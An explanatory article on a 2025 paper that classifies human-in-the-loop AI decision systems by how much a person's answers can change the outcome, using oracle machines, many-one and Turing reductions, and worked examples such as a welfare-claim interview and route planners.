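# Classifying human oversight of AI by how much control the human holds

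## What are human-in-the-loop systems, oracles and reductions?

A human-in-the-loop system is a decision process that combines machine steps with human input while it runs. For example, a program may score loans that a bank clerk then signs off, or suggest diagnoses from which a doctor chooses. Companies and lawmakers often treat the person's presence as a safeguard, but how much control the person has varies a great deal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying these systems by what the person's input can do to the result. The classification combines the vocabulary of "loops" that engineers and regulators use with computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve.

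### The loop vocabulary

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, and engineers call that cycle a control loop. People became part of these systems as supervisors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a paper on how societies could govern algorithms, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the loop by itself. Researchers in human-computer interaction took up the idea, and people now also apply it to machine learning and robots.

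Four labels are in common use. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection regulator issued in January 2020, defines three of them with examples. A person is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect without their affirmative action, like a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition but makes the final decision. A person is *on the loop* (or "over" it) when they supervise a process and can take control if something unexpected happens, like a driver using a GPS navigator. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can override the system, as with an online shop's program that recommends products. The fourth label, *in command*, describes people who decide how a system works at a high level. The manager of that online shop would be in command if they decided which goods the program may recommend and whether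 to use it at all.

None of these labels specifies how much the person can change. The PDPC describes a human in the loop as "retaining full control", but it also counts "a human command to proceed with a given decision" as enough. A program that shows the doctor one diagnosis and one treatment, then waits for the doctor to press a button, meets that standard. So does a program that lists six diagnoses with the evidence for each and leaves the choice open. The doctor can bring about only two results with the first program, the suggested treatment or nothing, but at least six with the second. The framework does require that the doctor get enough information to decide, which helps the doctor decide well but doesn't add options.

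The driver in the example has more say over the outcome than the doctor with one button, because the driver picks among several routes and can change the parameters during the trip. This makes the label "on the loop" even odder, since it sounds like less control than "in the loop".

A label also depends on what counts as part of the process. The framework classifies shop recommendations as out of the loop, and rates the harm from a bad one as low because shoppers decide for themselves whether to buy. But if the shopper counts as part of the process, it includes a person who can accept or ignore each recommendation. The same document gives two labels to Suade Labs, a company whose software prepares regulatory data for financial institutions. It classifies the software's compliance results as in the loop and the tuning of the model behind them as over the loop.

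Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the loop terms "vexingly ambiguous". They note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly asks to label the examples it is least certain about, and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The system learns directly from the annotator's answers, while the manager may never change a hiring decision. The annotator also helps train the system, whereas Chiodo and colleagues consider only human input to a system in use. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise writes in a checklist on automated decisions that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented in practice".

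Comparing designs requires a way to write down where each process takes input from a person and what can happen next for each possible answer. Computability theory has had a notation for something very similar since 1939.

### Computable functions and oracles

A function is a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. Both can be strings of symbols, which can encode numbers, loan applications or entire programs. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules, and it can compute whatever an ordinary program can. Under the standard definition, given in lecture notes such as Georgia Tech's *Undecidability by Reduction*, a function $f$ is *computable* if there is a Turing machine that, started with any input $w$ on its tape, halts with $f(w)$ on the tape. In plain words, some program always stops and gives the right answer.

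A function $f$ is *total* on a set $W$ of inputs if $f(w)$ has a value for every $w$ in $W$. Many programs do not compute a total function, because they run forever on some inputs without producing a value.

A function can have an answer for every input even though no program finds them all. The best-known example is the halting problem. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ask whether each one eventually stops when given its own number as input. Every program either stops or runs forever, so the function that answers this question is total, but it is not computable. The proof below goes back to Alan Turing and follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*.

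Suppose some program D answered the question correctly for every number. Then a programmer could write a new program that takes a number, runs D on it, stops if D's answer is "runs forever", and loops forever if D's answer is "stops". The new program has its own number, $j$. Given $j$ as input, it stops exactly when D's answer is that it runs forever. So D is wrong about $j$, and no program can answer the question correctly for every number.

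In 1939 Turing considered what a machine could do with outside help on problems like this one. The help comes from an *oracle*, which answers any question of a given kind in a single step. How it finds the answers does not matter, as East Carolina University's course notes *Turing Reductions* stress, because the oracle machine is purely a mathematical concept.

Chiodo and colleagues use a formal definition in which an oracle machine $T^\bullet$ is a deterministic machine with a work tape, a second tape for the oracle, and certain special "oracle states". Any function $f$ turns it into a complete machine, $T^f$, which computes as usual until it enters an oracle state. Then $f(w)$ replaces the word $w$ on the oracle tape, and the computation continues. When the machine halts, the output is whatever is on the oracle tape. $T^\bullet$ is thus a program with gaps for answers from outside, which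 $f$ supplies.

### Many-one and Turing reductions

A reduction solves one problem using answers to another. The two kinds of reduction relevant here differ in how the machine may use the oracle.

A function $g$ is *many-one reducible* to $f$ if there is a computable function $h$ such that

$$g(x) = f(h(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The machine uses a function $h$ to turn the input into one question, sends it to the oracle, and returns the answer unchanged. The "many" means that $h$ may turn many different inputs into the same question. For yes-or-no problems, the condition becomes that $x$ belongs to the set $A$ if and only if $h(x)$ belongs to the set $B$. Emil Post introduced this notion in 1944. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an oracle can determine whether any given program stops on any given input. To find out whether program $x$ stops on its own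 number, the machine sends the oracle the pair $(x, x)$ and returns its answer.

A function $g$ is *Turing reducible* to $f$ if there is an oracle machine $T^\bullet$ such that

$$T^f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Here the machine may make any finite number of queries, base each one on the earlier replies, and continue computing after the last reply.

A short program in the course notes from East Carolina University illustrates the form of a Turing reduction. It finds the first prime after $n$ by querying an oracle that recognises primes. Starting from 24, it queries 25, 26, 27 and 28, gets a no each time, then queries 29, gets a yes and outputs 29. Starting from 28, it needs only one query. No fixed number of queries is enough for every starting point, because the gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long. The example doesn't show the power of a Turing reduction, because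 an ordinary program can test for primes without an oracle.

Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction that queries the oracle once and returns its answer unchanged. The reverse is not true, even for Turing reductions limited to one query. For example, a machine can decide the complement of the halting problem by querying a halting oracle once and reversing the answer, but there is no many-one reduction from the complement to the halting problem.

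### The halting problem and its complement

The halting problem $K$ is the set of programs that stop when given their own number as input, and its complement is the set of programs that run forever on that input. Chiodo and colleagues mention in a footnote that $K$ reduces to its complement by a Turing reduction with one question, but not by a many-one reduction.

The first half is almost trivial. If the oracle answers questions of the form "does program $i$ run forever?", we can tell whether program $i$ stops by asking the oracle and outputting the opposite of its answer.

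A many-one reduction rules out that last step, since the oracle's reply has to be the output. All the computation would have to happen before the question. The reduction would need a computable function $h$ that turns each program $i$ into another program $h(i)$, such that $i$ stops exactly when $h(i)$ runs forever. Each program gets its own number as input throughout. If such an $h$ existed, $i$ would run forever exactly when $h(i)$ stops.

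If $h$ existed, we could run two computations in parallel. The first would run program $i$. The second would compute $h(i)$ and run that program. If $i$ stops, the first computation finishes. If $i$ runs forever, $h(i)$ stops and the second computation finishes. Exactly one of them would finish, and we could tell whether $i$ stops by seeing which one. This would decide the halting problem without an oracle, which Turing proved impossible, so $h$ cannot exist.

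Textbooks usually explain this in terms of lists. A program can list the members of $K$ by running every program in turns and writing down the ones that stop, but no program can list the members of the complement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if $A$ is many-one reducible to $B$ and a program can list $B$, then a program can list $A$. If $h$ reduced $K$ to its complement, it would also reduce the complement to $K$, so a program could list the complement, which is impossible.

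The number of questions is the same in both halves of the example, so the reductions differ only in what happens after the oracle replies. In a many-one reduction, the reply is the result, while a Turing reduction can use the reply in further computation, even changing a yes to a no.

### From oracles to people

Chiodo and colleagues replace the oracle with a person. The oracle machine $T^\bullet$ is the decision process, including all its software. The person supplies the answer function $f$, which gives their reply to each query the machine may make. The developer designs $T^\bullet$ without knowing $f$. A developer who knew what the person would answer, or how they would work it out, could program that in and do without the person.

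The paper models a person as an answer function $f$, but does not require the person's answers to be correct, truthful or even consistent. Someone who answers the same question differently in the evening still fits the scheme, because the time of day can count as part of the question. The paper's example is a study of radiologists, whose judgements of prostate scans grew more pessimistic later in the day. Several people can also take turns and jointly provide one answer function. Since almost any behaviour corresponds to some answer function, modelling a person as $f$ tells us very little about how they behave. The formalism can describe what a person's answers are able to change, but whether the person will answer well is an empirical question.

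Maurice Chiodo led the project behind *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* and wrote the paper with Dennis Müller, Paul Siewert, Jean-Luc Wetherall, Zoya Yasmine and John Burden. Their affiliations range from mathematics education and computer science to law. They released the paper in May 2025, revised it that September, and presented it at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The paper addresses token involvement, in which a company adds a person to an automated process, presents this as a safety measure, and gives the person little real power. The worry is older than the paper. *Society-in-the-Loop* had already criticised the assumption that putting a human expert in the loop solves the problem of regulation. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms tend to leave the flaws in place while giving the algorithms legitimacy and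 protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, while the faulty system stays in use.

One of the six authors also encountered this attitude while advising more than 25 AI startups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Several times, this author heard some version of the claim that a given problem would be human error, so the company was not responsible for it.

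Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of design. In the first, the person can only stop the machine or let it finish. In the second, a many-one reduction, the machine asks the person one question and outputs the answer. In the third, a Turing reduction, the machine repeatedly asks the person questions whose answers affect the result. The researchers hope that regulators who can tell these designs apart will be less likely to accept a token human as oversight.

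## How does the classification separate ratifying a decision from shaping it?

Chiodo and colleagues sort a design into one of the three kinds by looking at what the process could still output after each answer the person might give. The person is ratifying a decision if they can only let the machine finish or stop it, and helping to shape the decision if different answers lead to different possible outputs.

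Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) had already treated a person as an oracle in *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation*, which introduced a "Human Oracle Model" to measure how much human processing power an algorithm uses. Chiodo and colleagues use the oracle to work out how much a person's answers can change.

### The computation tree

The developer of an oracle machine $T^\bullet$ doesn't know the person's answer function $f$, but can still draw the computation tree, which maps every way the complete process $T^f$ might go.

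Each tree covers one fixed input, such as one claimant's file at a welfare office. The machine is deterministic, so while it works alone, each step has only one possible next step and the tree is a single line. When the machine puts a question to the person, the line forks into one branch for each possible answer. Such a fork is a *human query*. The machine then continues along each branch, perhaps to another fork. If it halts, the path ends in an output. A particular person's answers determine one path through the tree.

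Because the input is fixed, only answers given during the run create forks in the tree. A driver who types a destination into a route planner affects the route, but the planner has the destination before it starts, so the destination creates no fork.

For any point $v$ in the tree, let $R(v)$ be the set of outputs at the ends of the paths that start at $v$. At the root, this set contains everything the process could output for that input. As the run goes on, the set stays the same or shrinks, because each answer rules out the paths on the other branches. When the machine halts, one output is left.

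### Real queries and the stop symbol

Chiodo and colleagues give the emergency stop its own symbol, "!", and leave it out when they compare answers, because a person near almost any machine can stop it in some way, even if only by ignoring the result. If that option counted as influence, the human would have a say in nearly every supervised system.

A query is *real* if at least two of its possible answers, not counting "!", lead to different sets of possible outputs. If answer $a$ leads to the point $v_a$ and answer $b$ to the point $v_b$, the query is real when

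$$R(v_a) \neq R(v_b) \quad \text{for some answers } a, b \text{ other than } !$$

Suppose a program asks an official whether to display a file in English or Spanish. The answer changes which text the machine loads next, but the same awards remain possible, so this is not a real query. A box that the official must tick to confirm that they have read the summary is not a real query either, and a developer can add any number of such clicks without adding one.

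The definition also deals with a more cynical design, in which the machine prompts a human for a difficult judgement and then doesn't use it. Every answer leads to the same outputs, so the query isn't real, although Chiodo and colleagues loosely call it a query when they discuss this kind of facade.

A real query can still be silly. In the paper's example, the machine asks the human "What is 1+1?" The query is real if the machine would produce one output after "2" and another after "3", even though it could easily have done the sum itself. Chiodo and colleagues note that a series of such questions may fall short of the "meaningful" or "effective" human input that the law requires. Their definition tests whether an answer has an effect, so a separate test would be needed to establish whether the question needed a person.

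### The three classes

The number and position of the real queries determine the class. Chiodo and colleagues match each class to a notion from computability theory:

| Class | Real queries in each run | What the person can do | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the machine finish, or stop it | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Give the answer that becomes the output | Many-one reduction |
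| Involved interaction | More than one | Give answers that the machine uses as it continues | Turing reduction |

In trivial monitoring, the machine can compute an output for every input without help, and the person only decides whether to let it through. In an involved interaction, the number of queries the machine sends the person may have no limit set in advance.

The words "in each run" make the classes stricter than they may look. Chiodo and colleagues write that to show a design is an involved interaction, one has to show that the machine always makes more than one real query. An endpoint action likewise requires that the machine always makes one, and that it can't produce an output by itself. It's easy to establish that a human is present, but establishing how much the machine will require of them means examining every path the process could take, including rare ones.

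The May 2025 version of the paper applies the scheme to ten design patterns for human-in-the-loop systems that Jakob Andersen and Walid Maalej published in 2024. Three of the ten concern systems in use rather than in training. In "Recommendation System", a person makes the final decision based on the machine's output. In "Thumbs up or Thumbs down", a person accepts or corrects the output. In "Active Moderation", a person takes over the tasks that the AI can't do reliably. Chiodo and colleagues class all three as either endpoint action or trivial monitoring, and none as involved interaction.

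The "always" matters in active moderation because the AI handles some cases without a human. The label "endpoint action" fits only the cases that the AI passes on to a person, so a company that applied it to its whole service would overstate the human's part.

Chiodo and colleagues also noticed that none of the ten patterns lets the person abort a task instead of correcting it. The person therefore has to be as good at the task as the AI, even though recognising a mistake might have been enough.

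### Three route planners

The paper illustrates the classes with a program that plans car journeys. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the program shows one route, and the driver decides whether to take it. In an endpoint action, the program shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one.

In an involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when they are travelling, computes a little, asks when they need to arrive, and then asks what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Earlier answers can determine later questions, so the program can't ask everything at the start. The result may be a route, or it may be advice to take the train, go on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or stay at home because of the weather.

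This comparison makes the involved interaction look slightly better than it should. The third planner asks more questions, but its developer has also given it more kinds of output, such as trains and other dates, which a planner that asked only one question could offer too. Keeping the possible outputs the same helps show what the questions contribute.

### One welfare claim, three designs

Suppose a welfare office has to decide a claim for housing support. The claimant has a back injury, receives some money from a brother, and recently turned down a job. The office can make a full award, a partial award or no award. Stopping the machine leaves the claim undecided, which is different from making no award.

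**The confirmation screen.** The machine reads the file, calculates a partial award, and shows it to an official. The tree has one fork:

- Confirm: partial.
- Stop: no output, and the claim remains undecided.

Apart from stopping the system, the official can only answer "Confirm". There is no other answer to compare it with, so there is no real query, and the design is trivial monitoring. The official can't bring about a full award or a refusal, whatever they think of the file. Another claimant might get a full award from the same system, but only because a different file went in. A second confirmation screen, or a manager who also has to confirm, would add forks but no new outputs.

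The classification depends on what the office does with a stopped claim. If clerks record it as a refusal, the stop button means "none", so the query gives the official a real choice between a partial award and no award. An auditor who sees only the screen can't tell which of these systems is in use.

**The menu.** The machine now scores all three awards by how well they fit the file, giving 0.7 to partial, 0.2 to full and 0.1 to none. The official picks one, and the office pays it. There is again one fork:

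- Full: full.
- Partial: partial.
- None: none.
- Stop: no output.

The official's three possible answers lead to three different outputs, so the query is real. The query comes at the end and its answer is the output, which makes this an endpoint action. In the notation of a many-one reduction, $x$ is the file, $h(x)$ is the menu with its scores, and $f(h(x))$ is the official's choice.

The scores may sway the official, who can still choose any of the three awards, including the one that scored 0.1. The developer could remove some of these options by setting a minimum score for display. With a minimum of 0.15, the official could choose only full or partial. With a minimum of 0.5, only partial would remain, and the menu would become a confirmation screen. Changing this one setting can therefore move a system from one class to another.

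The many-one form also allows no work after the official chooses an award. If the machine then replaced unlawful awards, the output would not always be the official's choice.

**The interview.** In the third design the official never picks an award. The machine asks for findings about the claimant, and the first answer determines the second question:

- Does the injury rule out work?
  - Yes: full or partial remain possible. The machine asks whether the claimant can rely on the brother's money.
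    - Yes: partial.
    - No: full.
  - No: partial or none remain possible. The machine asks whether the claimant had a good reason to turn down the job.
    - Yes: partial.
    - No: none.

The official can also stop the machine at either question. The question about the injury is real because one answer leaves {full, partial} and the other leaves {partial, none}, sets that overlap but differ. Both follow-up questions are real too, since each answer leads to a different award. Every run that reaches an award contains two real queries, so the design is an involved interaction.

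The official can reach all three awards through either the menu or the interview, so moving from an endpoint action to an involved interaction changes how they reach an outcome but adds no new ones. With the menu, the official can choose any award in one step without giving a reason. In the interview, they decide the facts about the claimant, and the machine's rules determine the award from those findings. Once they have answered that the injury rules out work, they can't refuse the claim, even if they think they should.

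An official who wants to depart from the rules would find that easier with the menu, while one who wants each finding to count would prefer the interview. Replacing the confirmation screen with either one is a much clearer gain, because it gives the official three possible awards instead of one.

### Guessing an integer

It is fairly easy to see which questions are real in the interview, but not in a small arithmetical example that Chiodo and colleagues give.

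A machine's task is to guess an integer $n$. It is given only that $n = m + k$ for integers $m$ and $k$. It first queries whether $m$ is even, then whether $k$ is even.

Whichever first answer the machine gets, it does not narrow down $n$ at all, because every integer is the sum of an even integer and some other integer, and also of an odd integer and some other integer. So this query isn't real.

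The second answer determines whether $n$ is even or odd. If $m$ and $k$ are both even or both odd, $n$ is even, and otherwise $n$ is odd. The question about $k$ is therefore real, because different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs.

Without the question about $m$, the only question left is whether $k$ is even. The machine has no information about $m$, so the answer does not narrow down $n$ at all. The question about $k$ is no longer real, though its wording and answer have not changed. If both questions come in the opposite order, the one about $m$ becomes the real one.

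Nobody can tell whether a query is real by looking at it alone, because that depends on what the machine already knows and what it does afterwards. An auditor who marked the screens that looked important could therefore miscount the real queries. The count can also understate the person's part. For example, the machine needs both answers to find the parity of $n$, but only one of the queries is real. Chiodo and colleagues respond that a query is substantial only insofar as it leads to a real query, which gives the first question some indirect credit.

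### Fixed lists of questions

The welfare interview contains only three possible questions, so the office could print all three on one form and look up the award in a table. The table would match each of the eight possible combinations of answers to one of the three awards. Every claimant would get the same award as with the interview, provided the official answered the questions in the same way.

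Chiodo and colleagues use the example of a route planner that asks a fixed series of questions, such as whether the driver prioritises speed or efficiency and how far apart the fuel stations may be. They argue that asking a predetermined, finite set of questions one by one is computationally equivalent to asking one big question at the end, followed by a trivial operation. Logicians call this a bounded truth-table reduction, which lies between a many-one reduction and a full Turing reduction.

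The two versions of the paper classify this planner differently. The May 2025 version discusses it under complicated endpoint actions and says it "would almost appear to be an involved interaction". The September 2025 revision calls it an involved interaction, but one that doesn't fully use the potential of a Turing reduction. The revised label fits better with counting real queries, since an endpoint action has exactly one and this planner may have several. But a few sentences later the revision still ranks such designs below involved interactions, which is hard to reconcile with the new label.

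The equivalence covers what a process can compute, not the effort of answering. The May version points out that a person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions in a row but can't handle a single menu with $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) options. The sibling planner can't be flattened into a single menu if it may ask an unlimited number of questions.

Chiodo and colleagues chose not to name the intermediate types. One of these is "one round of ping-pong", in which the machine computes, hands over to the person, then uses the person's answer to finish the job. They wanted to examine the simplest and the most complicated ways a person's input can matter, and leave the rest to later work.

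### Why any person fits the tree

Each fork in the tree has a branch for every answer a person could give. A careful official follows one path through the interview, and a tired or prejudiced one may follow another, but the tree is the same for both. The class therefore depends on the machine $T^\bullet$, not on the person answering, so the scheme can also cover people who are mistaken or inconsistent, or who share the work.

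Chiodo and colleagues compare such a system to a randomised algorithm, which draws on a string of random bits. Any given string may lead to a wrong output. The designer doesn't choose the string, and tries to build an algorithm that gives the right output for most strings. A developer who builds a system around a human likewise doesn't choose the human's answers, and has to make the system work as well as it can with them. The comparison is limited because the designer knows how likely each string is, while the developer may have little idea how officials will behave.

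The machine has to take the human's answers into account, because there would be no point in asking if the developer regarded every answer as worthless. But developers should allow for mistakes, and Chiodo and colleagues explicitly advise them to expect answers that are untruthful or less than the best possible.

Law or morality can also require a human to answer a question that a machine could have answered just as well. In that case, according to the paper, the human's contribution is moral rather than strictly computational.

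Assuming so little about people has a drawback. If an official always clicks the highest-scoring award on the menu, the results are exactly the same as with the confirmation screen, but the menu still counts as an endpoint action because the official could have chosen differently.

### Stronger or weaker?

Chiodo and colleagues call the Turing reduction the stronger of the two reductions, although logicians usually call it the weaker one. Both agree that every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but they hold different things fixed when comparing the two.

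Logicians typically fix the problem $g$ and ask which oracles are enough to solve it. More oracles are enough when the machine may use them freely, so a logician learns less about the oracle from a Turing reduction than from a many-one reduction, which is harder to obtain and therefore a stronger result.

Chiodo and colleagues hold the oracle $f$ fixed and ask which problems it can help to solve. For the welfare office, this means taking the abilities of its current officials as given. Turing reductions are stronger in the sense that, with the same officials, they solve every problem that many-one reductions solve, and generally some others.

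The welfare designs roughly illustrate the difference. To use the menu well, an official has to weigh the whole file and know which award the rules call for. In the interview, the official has to judge whether an injury rules out work or whether a brother's help is reliable, and the machine applies the rules. Someone who understands claimants but not housing law may do well in the interview and badly with the menu. According to the paper, a machine restricted to many-one reductions generally needs a more competent human.

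Chiodo and colleagues conclude from this that developers can make the range of solvable problems as large as possible by maximising the human's influence. That doesn't quite follow, because the mathematics establishes what *some* machine could do with the official's answers, and a developer still has to build that machine. A badly written interview will produce bad awards even if the official is excellent.

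The extra power also belongs to the human and the machine together, and the machine's part can work against the human. In the example of the halting problem and its complement, the Turing reduction succeeded because the machine reversed the oracle's answer. An interview program could likewise reverse an official's answers, treating each yes as a no. Its queries would still be real, because different answers would still lead to different awards, and the design would still be an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues call a system that deliberately goes against the human's input "completely immoral", but that is an ethical objection, and the definitions alone don't exclude such a system.

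### What more questions are supposed to achieve

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for four reasons, which they believe together make a system more reliable. They argue from how the designs work and report no experiments comparing them. Some of their claims follow from the definitions, while others depend on how people and developers behave.

The first reason is agency. By definition, the answer to a real query changes what is possible, so more real queries give the person more influence on the process and therefore on the outcome. They can't necessarily bring about more outcomes, as the menu and the interview show, and their answers may not reflect their own judgement.

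Chiodo and colleagues also expect the person to bring in their values more often, which would help keep the machine's work in line with them. Each real query is an opportunity to do so, but the developer writes the questions, and a question can be real without involving anything the person cares about. "What do you need to bring?" may change the route to the sibling's house, but it is only about luggage. The welfare interview has no question about whether the rules are fair, so an official who thinks they are unfair can express that only by stopping the machine or giving a false answer.

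The third reason is safety, because a person who takes part repeatedly has more chances to notice a problem and correct it before the machine produces its final output. The definitions guarantee repeated contact and that some answers make a difference, but they can't guarantee that the person notices anything. The machine has to show enough of its work for an error to be visible, and the person has to be paying attention. Among possible failures, the paper lists that prolonged interaction can cause fatigue and stress, and that biases can accumulate over many decisions. More questions could therefore make a system safer or less safe, and only observing people at work can establish which.

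The last reason is transparency. To ask a sensible question, the machine must first put some intermediate result into a form a person can understand, and the questions and answers leave a record that others can read. This is plausible for any system whose questions are clear, though Chiodo and colleagues also argue that involved interaction makes legal responsibility harder to assign.

They also claim that as the number of questions becomes very large, the hidden parts of the computation become proportionately small, giving people a very good overall understanding of it. The definitions don't support this, because they don't limit how much the machine may compute between questions. In the welfare interview, either a short written rule or a large neural network could turn the two answers into an award. The official would see the same questions in both cases, and the tree would have the same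 forks and awards. The claimant could find out why "none" was no longer possible after the first answer if the machine used the written rule, but might not be able to if it used the network, and ten more questions wouldn't necessarily help.

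## Where does the mathematics behind the classes hold, and where does it fail?

In computability theory, a reduction is a relation between two functions that holds if at least one machine can turn answers about one into answers about the other. Chiodo and colleagues instead use reductions to describe a particular machine that an office has already bought. Theorems about reductions therefore don't always apply to oversight designs, and some create problems for the three classes.

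### Between one question and unlimited questions

Many-one reductions allow one question, and Turing reductions allow any finite number. Logicians have studied several kinds of reduction in between, which differ in how much the machine must fix before it receives any answers.

In a *bounded truth-table reduction*, the machine writes down a list of at most $k$ questions in advance, where $k$ is the same for every input, along with a table that gives the output for every combination of answers. A *truth-table reduction* works in the same way, except that there is no overall limit on the length of the lists. In a *weak truth-table reduction*, the machine must still work out in advance a finite list that covers everything it might ask, but it doesn't need a table. It computes the output from the answers instead, and this computation may run forever on some combinations of answers that the oracle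 never gives.

A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one menu with $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ lines, one for each combination of answers. Ticking one line gives the machine the same information as the 20 answers, so it can calculate the same award.

When each answer determines the next question, a list written in advance has to include every question that might come up. If a run has $k$ yes-or-no questions, there is one possible opening question, up to two that might follow it, up to four after that, and so on:

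$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1.$$

The welfare interview has two questions in each run, and its printed form has three, which matches the formula. An interview with 20 questions in each run could need a printed form with 1,048,575 questions.

Some processes need the whole list. Suppose every fork in a process has a different question, every path ends in a different output, and the list leaves out the question $q$. Two officials could both give the answers that lead to $q$ and disagree only about $q$. The process would give them different outputs, but their answers to the list would be identical, so no table could produce both outputs. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025), a study of computability logic, accordingly treats $n$ queries in sequence and $n$ queries at once as different kinds of reduction.

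Another standard result, which Chiodo and colleagues don't discuss, makes the top class smaller than it looks. If a process finishes whatever the person answers, and each question has finitely many possible answers, then the computation tree for any given input is finite. If the tree were infinite, at least one branch at the first fork would have infinitely many points below it, so would at least one branch at the next fork along it, and so on. Following those branches would give a sequence of answers for which the process never finished.

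A finite tree has a longest path and a finite list of questions, so a truth table can replace it. This covers any route planner that works by buttons and always finishes, and any chatbot that always finishes and limits the length of messages. The planner for visiting a sibling can go beyond a truth-table reduction only if some answers keep it running forever or a question has infinitely many possible answers. Very few products need either, so in practice a fixed questionnaire and a long conversation differ mostly in how many questions they contain and whether those questions depend on earlier answers. The full power of a Turing reduction is rarely needed.

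### Why the equivalence fails for people

As Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could use a menu of 1,048,576 lines. Reading it at one line per second would take about 12 days without a break, while answering 20 questions at ten seconds each takes just over three minutes.

Unlimited patience wouldn't fully solve the problem. To merge the questions, the machine has to consult what the May 2025 version of the paper calls "a slightly different function", which gives all the answers at once. For a mathematical oracle, that function is just the separate answers side by side, but an official might judge the brother's money differently when the same form also mentions the job the claimant turned down. The form also includes questions that the interview would have skipped, such as whether someone who can't work had a good reason to refuse work.

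The paper accounts for inconsistent people by treating the time of a question as part of the question, which makes this worse. If other context counts in the same way, the same words in an interview and on a form are two different questions, and $f$ may return different answers to them. The assumption that lets $f$ fit anyone therefore also removes any guarantee that the interview and the form lead to the same award.

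### The same function with or without a person

A short theorem shows why the existence of a reduction is poor evidence that a person had any influence. If a set $A$ is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether something belongs to it, then $A$ is many-one reducible to any set $B$ that is neither empty nor everything.

To prove this, pick one member $b_1$ of $B$ and one non-member $b_0$, and define

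$$h(x) = \begin{cases} b_1 & \text{if } x \in A, \\ b_0 & \text{if } x \notin A. \end{cases}$$

A program can compute $h$ because it can decide $A$. By construction, $x$ belongs to $A$ exactly when $h(x)$ belongs to $B$, so $h$ is a many-one reduction from $A$ to $B$.

The theorem is standard, but Chiodo and colleagues don't apply it to oversight. Suppose a program can determine by itself which claims qualify for housing support. It could send an official "1+1=2" for each claim that qualifies and "1+1=3" for each one that doesn't, then use the official's answer of "true" or "false" as the decision. This has the exact form of a many-one reduction, but an official who can add contributes nothing to the decision because the program has already determined it.

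Such a system computes the same function as the program would alone, so no one could tell whether the official mattered, even from a complete record of which files led to which awards. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated interest in the function a system computes rather than the machine. If the official always picks the highest score, for example, the menu computes the same function as the confirmation screen, but the two designs belong to different classes.

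The definition of a real query avoids this problem, because it compares what would happen after different answers. An appendix to the paper also states the aim better, as finding out "how any reasonable such function could fit into the decision-making procedure". One can write this idea down by keeping the file $x$ fixed and varying the person:

$$\{\,T^f(x) : f \in F\,\},$$

where $F$ is the set of answer functions that one considers possible. If this set has only one member, no person in $F$ can change the result for that file.

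How much control the official has depends heavily on the choice of $F$. If $F$ contains every function, the official can influence the claim by insisting that 1+1 is 3, but not if $F$ contains only people who can add and answer honestly. The menu allows three awards if $F$ contains every function, but just one if it contains only officials who always accept the highest score. The computation tree corresponds to the widest possible $F$. Justifying a narrower one requires evidence about how people behave, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

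The paper has a reply to the sums example. It says that the human's operation in these systems is "precisely one which cannot be automated", so a question about 1+1 would have no place in them. If that meant that $f$ was uncomputable, the reply would work, because the combined system could then compute things that no program could compute alone. But an office that limits the length of files can receive only finitely many different files, so some program contains a table with the official's answer to each of them. That program exists mathematically even though nobody knows what to write in the table, so the function is computable.

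"Cannot be automated" must therefore mean that nobody currently knows how to write the program. That is a reasonable ground for asking a person, but computability theory doesn't deal with what developers know. The claim can also become false while the old system, with the same computation tree, is still in use.

Chiodo and colleagues say that they don't intend Turing machines as a practical model of modern systems, and that they borrow the concepts because this seems productive. They leave complexity theory, which limits the time and memory a machine may use, for later work, but it might suit their purpose better. Under those limits, a table of every possible file would be far too large to store, so the argument from finite files would fail. The theorem would still cover any decision a machine could make quickly by itself, which is where asking a person is most likely to be for show.

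### Designs that fit none of the classes

Suppose a bank clerk rates a business plan as weak, fair or strong, and a program turns the rating into an interest rate. The program makes only one real query to the clerk, which is too few for an involved interaction. The clerk's answer isn't the output, so the design isn't an endpoint action either. Chiodo and colleagues left this "one round of ping-pong" for later work, writing in a footnote, "It remains to be discussed when this distinction matters for human oracles."

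It matters at least when the clerk doesn't know what the program will do with the rating. If the screen shows that "fair" means 7%, choosing "fair" is the same as choosing 7% from a menu. If the screen doesn't show the rates, the clerk can change the rate but can't aim for a particular one. The bank can also change the conversion later without telling the clerk, whose screen will look the same.

Systems that consult a person only in some cases are a bigger problem because they are common. The paper's own example of an endpoint action is the security screening at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where two men allegedly brought in firearms in April 2025. AI scanners flagged visitors who might be carrying weapons, and staff then screened those visitors by hand. An endpoint action must always contain a real query, but this system often had none, because the scanner's result was final for any visitor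 it didn't flag.

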